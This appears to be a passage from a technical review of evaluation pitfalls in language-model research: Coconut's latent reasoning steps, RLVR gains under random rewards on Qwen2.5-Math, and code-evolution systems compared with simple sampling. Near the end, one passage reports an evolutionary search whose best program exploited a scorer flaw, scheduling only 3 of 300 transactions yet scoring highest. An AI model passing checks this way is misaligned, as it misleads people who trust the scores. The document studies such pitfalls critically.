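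On arithmetic, even fine-tuned models use their hidden steps. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one hidden step at a time to zero in Coconut and in CODI, a method that trains hidden steps to imitate a model that writes its reasoning. For several models, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers on GSM8k, but it mostly changed fewer than 10% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Aswal and colleagues transferred all the hidden steps from one arithmetic problem into a run on another. In the GPT-2 Coconut, this moved the output strongly towards the first problem's answer, so the hidden steps must carry information specific to the problem. The effect was negligible in the Llama Coconut.

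### How the dependence changes during training

All of these tests examine finished models. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) followed GPT-2 through Coconut's training on ProsQA. They edited the rules in 405 test questions so that the other option became correct, and checked whether the model changed its answer, as a model that searches through the rules should.

Over the stages with two and three hidden steps, accuracy on the original questions rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of correctly answered questions on which the model followed the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. In the version with the best validation score, that share was 16.6%, compared with 72.5% for a model that writes out its reasoning. On a set of 345 questions, Coconut scored 97% after edits that left the answer unchanged and 21% after edits that reversed it, so confusion at edited text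 does not fully explain its errors.

This is the most direct evidence against the search explanation for the fine-tuned model. Coconut's high score on ProsQA probably depends on some regularity in how the questions were built, though Jin and colleagues don't identify one.

To test what causes the decline, they held the model at two hidden steps for six extra rounds of training. The decline came six rounds later, at the first round with three hidden steps, so it is triggered by replacing written steps, not by the amount of training. In another run, they gave each hidden step its own target, the start of the category name that the replaced step had reached. By the end, this model followed 30% of the edits, compared with 10% under the ordinary schedule, and was also more accurate.

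The answer format may also affect how much Coconut relies on its hidden steps. Jin and colleagues trained Coconut on two versions of GSM8k and replaced its hidden steps with noise at different points in training. As training went on, the noise changed more and more of the answers when the model had to produce a number, but fewer and fewer when it only had to choose between two. Format is a plausible but unproven cause of this difference, because the two models were trained separately and the wrong options add information of their own. ProsQA also offers two options, so it may have been a poor test of hidden reasoning.

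### Being needed and working as described

Coconut's hidden steps show how easily being needed for accuracy comes apart from doing the job that the authors describe.

Fine-tuned models don't need the hidden steps on ProsQA, but the steps can still affect their answers. Deleting the steps from the Llama Coconut left its ProsQA accuracy exactly the same. But when Aswal and colleagues kept the steps and multiplied by ten the part of each one that the output was most sensitive to, 93% of the answers changed. Doing the same to a randomly chosen part changed none. Such a strong distortion never occurs in normal use, so this result shows what the steps could do to an answer, not what they usually do. The deletion test doesn't show that the model ignores its hidden steps, because the model may have another way to reach the answer that is enough when they are gone.

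On GSM8k the feedback is useful, but it is doubtful that it provides a chain of thought. When Li and colleagues disturbed a written step, the effect passed mainly to the next step, whereas in Coconut it often jumped from an early hidden step directly to the last one. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that Coconut's accuracy stayed between 31% and 34% when the number of hidden steps was raised from 6 to 21. One would expect a larger improvement if each extra step allowed another step of reasoning.

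Hao and colleagues had noted that a hidden step in an arithmetic problem often translates into a number from the correct working. Using GPT-2, Aswal and colleagues found that the slots matched some number in the correct working 45% of the time in Coconut and 62% in pause-as-thought, even though pause-as-thought was nine points less accurate on the task. In both, the match between a slot's position and the corresponding step of the working almost disappeared by the later slots. Readable intermediate results are therefore poor evidence that the feedback is helping.

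Changes to training can also make the model depend more on its hidden steps. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, changed Coconut's schedule to reuse data from earlier stages, and in the early stages they trained the model to predict only the next step, not the rest of the solution. With both changes, disrupting the hidden steps badly hurt accuracy on ProsQA. They take this as a sign that the model no longer relies on the shortcut. Aswal and colleagues caution that a model can depend heavily on its hidden steps without using them for the reasoning they are supposed to contain. Editing the rules, as Jin and colleagues did, would test this better than disrupting the steps again.

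## Reinforcement learning with random rewards

On ProsQA, Coconut's training schedule deserved most of the credit that had gone to its hidden reasoning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the featured component is part of the training itself: a signal that tells the model whether its answers are correct. Developers use RLVR to improve language models at mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers automatically. One round of training works like this:

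1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A checker compares each final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that rewarded answers become more likely and the others less likely.

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each answer with a group of answers to the same question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 answers out of 16 are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the answer, and a negative one lowers it. When all 16 answers earn the same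 reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

If a model scores higher after this training, it seems obvious that it learned from being told which answers were right.

### Replacing the checker with a coin flip

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by changing what earned a reward. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba specialised for mathematics and that many RLVR researchers use. They measured it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, where it scored 49.4% before the training. These are the gains after 300 training steps:

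| What earned a reward | Points gained |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Matching an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Chance: every answer had a 50% probability of a reward | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The random reward is a placebo. The model writes the same number of answers and goes through the same updates, but the reward contains no information about what it wrote. Substituting it for the true reward tests how much the correctness signal contributes, much like the random controls in interpretability research. In this pipeline, random rewards produced 74% of the gain from true rewards.

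Only the random reward is independent of what the model writes, which makes it a cleaner test than the wrong labels. To make the wrong labels, Shao and colleagues took the model's most common answer to each training question and kept only the questions where that answer was wrong, so the model trained on a different selection of questions. As they point out, these wrong answers may also be close to the right ones, so rewarding them can reinforce mostly sound reasoning.

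The figures above come from the June 2025 version, and those published in May differ. The first release reported gains of 28.8 points for true rewards and 24.6 for wrong labels after 150 steps. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, gave 24.6 for true rewards and only 15.8 for random ones in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. Some of this variation probably comes from measuring at different points in training, since random rewards work more slowly. In the June version's breakdown at step 150, the model trained on random rewards had reached 65.0%, a gain of 15.6 points. The abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, repeats the June figures of 29.1 and 21.4.

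### The same rewards on Llama and OLMo

Shao and colleagues ran the same rewards on eight more models, including some from Meta's Llama family and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo family. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0% on MATH-500, improved significantly with true rewards, and stayed roughly flat with random rewards and wrong labels. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% and improved only when the reward carried some information about correctness. Spurious rewards improved the Llama models little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse.

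The same placebo test on OLMo supports the usual explanation that the model learns from being told which answers are right. A researcher who had tested only one of the two models would have concluded either that correctness hardly matters (from Qwen) or that it is essential (from OLMo).

Many RLVR papers had tested only Qwen models. Shao and colleagues tested two published methods that train with very little supervision on ten models. One method rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer to the test questions, and the other trains on a single problem. Both worked consistently on Qwen models and, with few exceptions, failed on the others. Some failures may reflect a lack of tuning, because Shao and colleagues kept the original settings and used the same single problem for every model. Even so, a method that works only on Qwen, or needs tuning for each new model family, is less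 general than its first results suggested.

### Mathematics written as code

If the reward contains no information about what to learn, something already in the model must account for the gain. Shao and colleagues propose a habit they call code reasoning. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its answers to MATH-500. It could not run the code, so it also wrote a predicted output. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it.

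The share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more under every spurious reward, reaching 95.6% with random rewards. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from problems where the model had switched from ordinary language to code. True rewards also raised the use of code at first, but it later declined as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. This suggests that the model learned more from true rewards than just to use code.

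The habit may also explain why other model families didn't benefit. The Llama models wrote no code, so there was nothing to amplify. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned OLMo, wrote code 98.0% of the time, but reinforcing that habit would lower its accuracy, because it got only 21.0% of those answers right, compared with 40.0% in ordinary language.

These are correlations, so Shao and colleagues also changed the amount of code directly. They made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python, which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same statement lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

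In the opposite experiment, Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer that contained the word "python". The format reward, given for any boxed answer, then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the code explanation predicts. But training with wrong labels still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before, and the gains shrank only on harder competition problems. So more code is enough to produce a large gain, but not necessary. The researchers suggest that training also encourages other useful habits, such as less repetition, and they present code as a case study rather than a full explanation.

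### How noise could favour a habit

GRPO subtracts the group average, so with random rewards the expected advantage of every answer is zero, and the upward and downward pushes should cancel out. The fact that most of the rewarded answers are correct therefore doesn't explain why random rewards work, because most of the penalised answers are correct too.

Shao and colleagues argue that one part of GRPO, called clipping, prevents them from cancelling exactly. GRPO makes several updates using the same batch of answers, and for each token it tracks the ratio

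r = new probability / old probability.

Clipping keeps the model from changing too much at once. With the usual setting of 0.2, GRPO ignores upward pushes on a token once r exceeds 1.2 and downward pushes once r falls below 0.8. It still applies pushes that move r back toward that range.

A token that the model already chose with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach. Its probability therefore never enters the region above the limit, where only downward pushes count, but it can fall below the lower limit of 0.68, where only upward pushes count. On average, it drifts upwards. A token with probability 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, so it does not have this upward drift. Over many updates, whatever the model already tends to do becomes more common, and for Qwen2.5-Math that includes writing code.

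To test this, Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways. In one version they deleted it from the algorithm, and in the other two they changed the batch sizes so that each batch produced only one update and r stayed at 1. None of these versions improved reliably. Deleting clipping made training erratic, but some runs still reached high scores. The versions with changed batch sizes also made only an eighth as many updates, so they differed from the original in more than clipping.

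Oertell, Zhan and colleagues varied the whole algorithm instead. Two algorithms without this kind of bias did not change Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance under random rewards, but improved it under true rewards. With random rewards, GRPO raised performance on one random seed (the number that determines a run's random choices) and lowered it on another. In a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO moved towards whichever choice was more likely at the start. This supports the idea that GRPO reinforces behaviours a model already tends to produce, but the drop on one seed suggests that a single successful run with random rewards is weak evidence of a dependable gain.

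Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, published at ICLR 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, with settings modelled on those of Shao and colleagues, and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

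That calculation is less damaging than it sounds, because it compares only the sizes of the two parts. Under random rewards, the unclipped part has no consistent direction and should largely cancel out over many updates, while a much smaller push that always favours the same tokens could still add up. The training runs are better evidence. Both groups saw unclipped runs succeed, but they disagree about whether clipping makes the gain reliable. They also used different prompts, as Chen and colleagues told the model to put its final answer in a box using the default wording of another software package.

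Chen and colleagues also tested whether clipping helps by lowering entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are. Other researchers had reported that lower entropy improves reasoning. Entropy fell during training with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in both cases. When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems, from past rounds of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), its accuracy fluctuated without much improvement. Making a model's outputs less varied improves accuracy only if the model already tended to favour correct answers.

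Their own explanation is that stronger models suffer less from random rewards. If n of a group's G answers are correct, they define the expected damage as the learning signal that correct answers lose when random rewards replace true ones:

expected damage = n(G − n) / G.

With 16 answers, the damage is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. That fits their observation that strong models train more smoothly. But the formula is symmetrical, so the damage is also 1.75 when only 2 answers are correct. More importantly, the formula doesn't explain why the score should rise. It measures a loss relative to true rewards, and the expected push towards correct answers under random rewards is zero however strong the model is.

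*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two saved versions of an OLMo-2 model on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. One gained more on average, and its results varied more. The same number of correct answers happened to earn a reward in both cases, so that number can't explain the difference, which must come from something about the model being trained.

### Questions the model had already seen

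Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, doubt the assumption behind the dispute so far, that random rewards improve mathematical reasoning. MATH-500 is older than Qwen2.5, and its problems and solutions are widely available online. If Qwen2.5 was trained on them, random rewards might only be helping it recall answers it had already seen.

To look for leakage, Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the correct final answer 53.6% of the time. Llama3.1-8B's rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems released after Qwen2.5, Qwen's rate of exact completion fell to zero. This is strong evidence that Qwen had been trained on much of MATH-500, though it doesn't show that memorization caused the gains from random rewards.

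Wu and colleagues built a benchmark that could not have been in any model's training data, using a program to generate long arithmetic expressions from random numbers. Each expression took 5 or 10 steps to calculate. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of one length and tested it on 300 others. With true rewards, the model improved steadily until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most a marginal gain on the 5-step problems, which mostly disappeared on the 10-step ones. Inverted rewards, which favoured wrong answers, quickly ruined the model's performance.

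Wu and colleagues attribute the gains on MATH-500 to leakage rather than to Qwen's mathematical ability. But the clean benchmark differs from MATH-500 in more than whether the model has seen the problems. Evaluating a long expression to several decimal places is very different from solving a competition problem, and a habit that helps with one might be useless for the other. Its answers were also so hard to match exactly that Wu and colleagues replaced the usual 0-or-1 reward with one that gave partial credit for close answers. A matched control would have used new problems of the same kind as MATH-500, with the same scoring.

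The AIME comes closer, because it sets new problems of a similar style every year. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem, could complete 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 problems. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the model's score on the 2024 problems by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true rewards. On the 2025 problems, no substitute reward raised the score by more than 4.5 points, and true rewards had a clear advantage, as expected if the 2024 problems had leaked into its training data. However, each year's set has only 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points.

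Chen and colleagues report a counterexample outside the Qwen-Math models. They trained a Llama model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and random rewards improved it about as much as they improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In an unclipped run, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score collapsed. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model that may have seen the same leaked data, did not gain in the same way. They conclude from this that leakage doesn't account for the improvement.

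The smaller Qwen model is reasonable evidence that leakage alone isn't enough. The Llama result is much less helpful, because Chen and colleagues say that both the original Llama and the model this version was trained to imitate show contamination on MATH-500. The result shows that the effect extends beyond Qwen, but not that it holds on problems the model has never seen. Models trained this way also tend to write long answers, so this one may have gained partly by finishing more of them within the length limit.

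Leakage and code reasoning could both contribute to the gains from random rewards. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in familiar benchmark questions, but stopped writing code when they retold the questions with a different narrative. Lambert suggests that Qwen may have trained on MATH questions with the numbers changed. If so, the leaked material taught the model a way of solving problems as well as particular answers, and a test for memorised text alone would miss part of the effect.

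### A starting score that was too low

The size of a reported gain also depends on the score measured before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, the work on training with a single problem, and three papers on rewarding a model for its own confidence. They compared each paper's score for the model before reinforcement learning with the score in the model's official release or in an independent standardised evaluation. In most of the seven, the paper's score was so much lower that the real improvement was unclear. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly measured.

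They list four mundane causes: unsuitable sampling settings, limits on answer length, prompts that don't show the expected format, and programs that fail to find the answer in the model's text. A model that loses marks this way can gain many points just by learning to present its answers properly.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score on MATH-500 was 49.4% in *Spurious Rewards* and 64.3% in the standardised evaluation. In its summary of the paper, Graphcore Research subtracts this difference of about 15 points from the gains in the first release. That leaves roughly 15 points for true rewards, 10 for wrong labels, 5 for random rewards and nothing for the format reward. With the June figures, the same subtraction leaves 14.2, 9.2, 6.5 and −1.1 points, and it lowers the gain from random rewards from 74% to 46% of the gain from true rewards.

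This subtraction assumes that better measurement would raise the untrained model's score but not the trained models' scores. If it raised them all equally, the original gains would not change. The assumption is plausible if training mainly taught the format, because a better prompt would then help the trained models little. Chandak and colleagues did not rerun the trained models, and they ask researchers to release model weights and individual answers so that others can.

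Other experiments suggest that much of the gain was available without training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard formatting around a question, substantially lowered the base models' scores. They say most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only restored the score it had without the template. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the team behind the original experiment, using meaningless placeholder text as a prompt raised the same model's score by 19.4 points. Added to the starting score of 49.4%, that makes 68.8%, only two points below the score after 300 steps of training on random rewards.

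### What correct rewards still add

The fairest way to judge the correctness signal is to compare the model trained on true rewards with the one trained on random rewards, because their training was otherwise the same. They scored 78.5% and 70.8%, a difference of 7.7 points, which stays the same whether the untrained model's score should be 49.4% or 64.3%. The starting score changes how much of the improvement can be attributed to training of any kind. A paper that compares its method only with the untrained model combines that general effect of training with the effect of the correctness signal.

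The 7.7 points are an estimate for one model on one benchmark that the model had probably seen. They are also less certain than a test of 500 problems would suggest, since accuracy can rise or fall under GRPO with random rewards, depending on the seed. True rewards had less room to improve accuracy on MATH-500, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve many of the problems once it adopted the right habit or format. With OLMo, or on new arithmetic problems, true rewards improved accuracy a lot while random rewards had little effect.

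Inverted rewards destroyed Qwen's performance on arithmetic, so the experiment doesn't show that any reward will do, even for that model. When Shao and colleagues set the probability of a random reward to zero, the model didn't change, as the math of GRPO requires. Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing behavior, which helps only if that behavior is good. They carry no information about whether a new and unusual line of reasoning was right.

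The amount of training also matters, because a short run may do little more than bring out existing abilities, while a long one has more opportunity to teach new ones. Lambert points out that academic RLVR projects use far less computing than the leading companies do. He guessed in 2025 that OpenAI had used 1% to 3% of o1's total computing on training after the initial stage, and perhaps 10% to 30% for its successor, o3. Results from 300 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model are weak evidence of how much correct rewards contribute to those larger systems.

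Researchers still disagree about why random rewards worked so well on Qwen. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, compares clipping, leakage and model strength as explanations. It calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, but it finds agreement that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

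The June abstract of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work. The ICML abstract explains the result by clipping, even though Chen and colleagues had challenged that explanation in the meantime. The ICML version's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the clipping explanation, is to test RLVR methods on several model families and include spurious rewards as a routine control. For a new reward method, this control means one extra run per family with rewards drawn at random. In the experiments of Shao and colleagues, a run took about 24 hours on eight graphics processors.

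## Evolving programs compared with sampling them at random

Code evolution is a family of methods that look for a good computer program by having a language model repeatedly rewrite earlier ones. The component being tested here is the search procedure, which decides which of the model's outputs to build on. It operates after training is finished, unlike the training signal that random rewards replaced. Some of these systems run to thousands of lines of code, and a much simpler alternative is to ask the model for many programs and keep the best.

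### How the search works

The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AlphaEvolve*. It needs a problem where a computer can score every candidate automatically. In circle packing, for example, the task is to fit 26 circles into a square of side 1 without overlaps, making the sum of their radii as large as possible. Each candidate is a program that outputs the circles' positions and sizes, and the scorer checks for overlaps and adds up the radii. The search then repeats a loop:

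1. The system picks a "parent" from the programs stored so far, usually along with a few others for inspiration.
2. A language model reads them with their scores and proposes a new version.
3. The scorer runs the new program.
4. The system stores the result, and good programs become likely parents for later rounds.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares this to natural selection, with the language model supplying mutations and the scorer measuring fitness.

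Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, presented an open-source system from the company Sakana AI that needs far fewer attempts. Its rule for choosing parents gives each program the weight

weight = σ(λ(F − m)) × 1 / (1 + N),

where F is the program's score, m is the median score, N is the number of times the program has already been a parent, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant λ sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. Of two programs with equal scores, one that has never been a parent is four times as likely to be picked as one that has been a parent three times. ShinkaEvolve also keeps separate subpopulations called islands, rejects near-duplicates, and learns which of several language models is most useful. It beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing after about 150 programs.

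Lange and colleagues ablated the rule ShinkaEvolve uses to select which program to rewrite. On circle packing, the rule did better than always rewriting the best program so far or always rewriting the initial program. But both alternatives were variants of their own pipeline, with everything else set up for ShinkaEvolve.

### Two baselines that don't select by score

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, February 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. Risi works at Sakana AI, and Lange helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs, so they are unlikely to have set up the system carelessly.

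**Independent random sampling** sends the same prompt to the model up to 2,000 times, so no program influences another, then runs every program and keeps the best.

**Sequential conditioned sampling** starts with 20 programs generated from the plain prompt. For each program in the next generation, it adds to the prompt three randomly chosen programs that ran successfully in the previous generation, along with their scores. After ten generations it starts again from scratch. Six trials produce 1,200 programs.

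The first baseline removes the evolutionary search altogether. The second ignores scores when choosing which three programs to show the model, but still includes their scores, so the model can borrow from the best of the three. It therefore tests whether a search needs an elaborate selection rule, not whether it benefits from feedback. Gideoni and colleagues describe both baselines as simple forms of code evolution.

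### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues took nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper and allowed each method $20 of model use per problem, which bought ShinkaEvolve 500 to 800 rounds. Every method got the same prompt, with minimal expert knowledge. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and conditioned sampling on six. Three of the nine show the range of outcomes (higher is better in each):

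| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |

The kissing number is how many equal spheres can touch a central one. The Heilbronn problem places points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. In the last problem, the program constructs a step function that proves a bound on a constant.

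"Matched or beat" includes two ties for each baseline. Excluding these, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems and lost on five, while conditioned sampling won four and lost three. One of those losses was circle packing, by 2.63590 to 2.63598. The claim that simple methods are competitive therefore rests mainly on conditioned sampling. Independent sampling usually did worse than ShinkaEvolve, though often not by much, and it was easy to run in parallel. Both baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

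The comparison replaces the whole pipeline, so it can't isolate the effect of the selection rule. Both baselines used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas ShinkaEvolve also used two cheaper, weaker models from the same family. ShinkaEvolve often edits part of a file, while the baselines write each program in full. Either difference could have helped or hurt the baselines. The result is still useful to someone deciding how to spend $20, who is choosing between whole pipelines.

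### Hints in the prompt

ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing includes the best known sum of radii, suggests putting larger circles in the centre and smaller ones at the edges, and names a suitable optimisation routine. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt and the same settings.

Six runs are too few to measure the effect. If the hints made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded anyway, there would be a one-in-five chance that all three runs with hints succeeded. But the experiment does show that, in a comparison of search methods, a method tested with its own expert prompt may get credit for success that the prompt caused.

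Giving every method the same hints doesn't fully solve the problem. ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt made both baselines worse, lowering independent sampling from 2.632 to 2.626 and conditioned sampling from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints were written to correct mistakes ShinkaEvolve tends to make. In an earlier version of their work, a different prompt let independent sampling match ShinkaEvolve's best packing with 1,000 programs. It included a function that calculates the largest possible radii exactly, so the model only had to find good positions for the circles.

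### Changing the problem instead of the search

The largest improvement came from rewriting one of the problems, the uncertainty inequality. It concerns a function f and its Fourier transform, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Each has a distance from zero beyond which it is never negative. The product of these two distances can't be smaller than some constant, and any particular f gives an upper bound on that constant, so the goal is to find an f with a small product.

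AlphaEvolve built f from four standard polynomials, as earlier mathematicians had, which left three coefficients to choose. The mathematicians' best bound was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines improved it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With this formulation, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The new formulation lowered the bound by 0.0039, roughly twenty times as much as searching within the old one had.

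Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the space of possible solutions matters far more than the search algorithm. That is clearly right for this problem, but it has only three coefficients to choose, so any competent search should find the optimum. When every method reaches the same ceiling, the tie can't show which search is better. Three further tests have the same weakness. They made problems artificially harder to do well on, for example by limiting circles to a radius of 0.1, and again the methods scored the same or nearly the same. On the kissing number problem, where no method was near a ceiling, the scores ranged from 402 to 438, while AlphaEvolve had reached 593.

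Crediting a discovery to the evolutionary search leaves out the work people do to formulate the problem, which can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions.

### Choosing agent designs on three noisy evaluations

Code evolution can also design agent scaffolds, programs that call a language model several times and combine its answers. Gideoni and colleagues compared independent sampling with ShinkaEvolve and an older system, ADAS, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. A scaffold could call a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, up to ten times per question. Each method tried dozens of scaffolds on the 30 questions from 2024, running most scaffolds three times, and kept the most accurate one. The researchers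 then tested the selected scaffolds on the 2025 competition.

All three winning scaffolds did worse on the test than majority voting, which means asking the model the same question five or ten times and taking the most common answer. The winners' scores fell by more than 10 percentage points between the two competitions, while the majority-voting score fell by about 5. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but that doesn't explain why the winners' scores fell further.

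The main cause of the extra loss is picking the highest of many noisy scores. A scaffold can score well because it is good or because it was lucky, and the top scorer is usually both. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 60 runs through the questions to bring the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy down to half a point. With three runs, it would be about 0.5 × √(60/3) = 2.2 points. If 50 scaffolds were all equally good, the best score among them would then be about 5 points too high on average, which is about the size of the extra loss.

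The apparent difference between the two methods was noise. When the researchers ran the chosen scaffolds ten times, accuracy on the 2024 questions fell, and ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat the one from independent sampling with a probability of 0.49.

Running every scaffold many times would take too much compute, so Gideoni and colleagues propose an evaluation cascade that gives every scaffold a quick test, then retests only the top fifth or so more thoroughly. They also replaced average accuracy with the probability that one run of a scaffold would beat one run of each rival. With both changes, independent sampling found a better scaffold, even though the programs were generated in the same way. That scaffold was still only about as good as a majority vote over ten answers, which needs no search.

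### Competitions

Conditioned sampling scored higher than AIDE, a code-evolution system built for machine-learning competitions, on six of ten Kaggle competitions, with 24 hours for each. Independent sampling scored higher than AIDE on only two. Both baselines needed an extra step in which the model was given error messages and repaired its program, because first attempts almost never ran. Sampling therefore needed feedback about errors here, but not selection by score.

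The last domain was a set of ten hard optimisation tasks from programming contests. With 50 programs per task, each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten, the most one-sided result in the paper. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve may waste attempts on partial edits or commit too early to a poor line of development, but they didn't test either explanation.

### More runs and larger budgets

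Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem, because one problem cost more than $70 across the three methods. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) show in *Evolution or Illusion?* that relying on a single run is risky. They ran three other evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between data centres, EvoX ranked last on average with one run per system, but first when they compared each system's best of 40 runs. A different run of ShinkaEvolve could easily have changed some of the nine results.

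AlphaEvolve is a closed system, so Gideoni and colleagues had to use its published scores, which came from an unknown and probably much larger budget. Conditioned sampling matched or beat those scores on four of the nine problems. Low-budget methods can therefore sometimes reach the same bounds, but this comparison can't show what evolution contributed to AlphaEvolve's results.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same IBM group, tests evolution against independent sampling on a much larger scale. It uses 600 runs of 200 steps, and 8,000 independent samples for each task. A step of evolution uses about six times as many tokens as a fresh sample because its prompt includes earlier programs, so the paper compares the two methods at equal token counts. With GPT-5 mini, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less on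 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system. On the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it beat sampling by 23% to 28%.

Counting tokens made less difference than the title suggests, lowering evolution's average lead from 9% to 7% and bringing one more combination within 5%. Checking the winning programs mattered much more. On a task about scheduling 300 database transactions, one system seemed to beat sampling by a factor of five, but its best program had scheduled only three of them and the scorer failed to detect this. Without such programs, the lead was 2%. Selecting the highest score favors programs that benefit from flaws in the scorer, just as it favors lucky scaffolds.

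A small percentage difference can also be important. AlphaEvolve improved the circle-packing record by less than 0.1%, from 2.634 to 2.63586. In the IBM tests, two of the evolutionary systems led by 4% on that problem, which puts independent sampling at roughly 2.53, well below the record. Gideoni and colleagues got 2.632 from independent sampling with a stronger model, so how much the search adds seems to depend on the model. The IBM group found the same when it moved its three system-design tasks to Gemini 2.5 Flash, where evolution led by 30% on average and by 53% to 59% on Cloudcast.

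### Keeping only the best program

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) describes a method between independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve that adds only selection by score. Hill sampling generates up to 512 edits of one program, keeps the best if it scores at least as well as the original, and repeats. On circle packing, it clearly beat repeated edits of the initial program, and its best run reached 2.635983 after 14 rounds, slightly better than any earlier published result. On one other problem, the methods ended with about the same score, and on Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, hill sampling had the best single run.

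Hill sampling's best results beat both of Gideoni and colleagues' baselines on circle packing and minimum overlap, but were worse than both on the third problem, which concerns sums and differences of sets. The models and budgets differ, so the comparison isn't matched, but the runs by Beck and colleagues suggest that selection by score can help. Those runs also qualify the finding about hints, because removing the expert prompt and starting code had no effect on circle packing, but removing the starting code hurt performance on the minimum-overlap problem.

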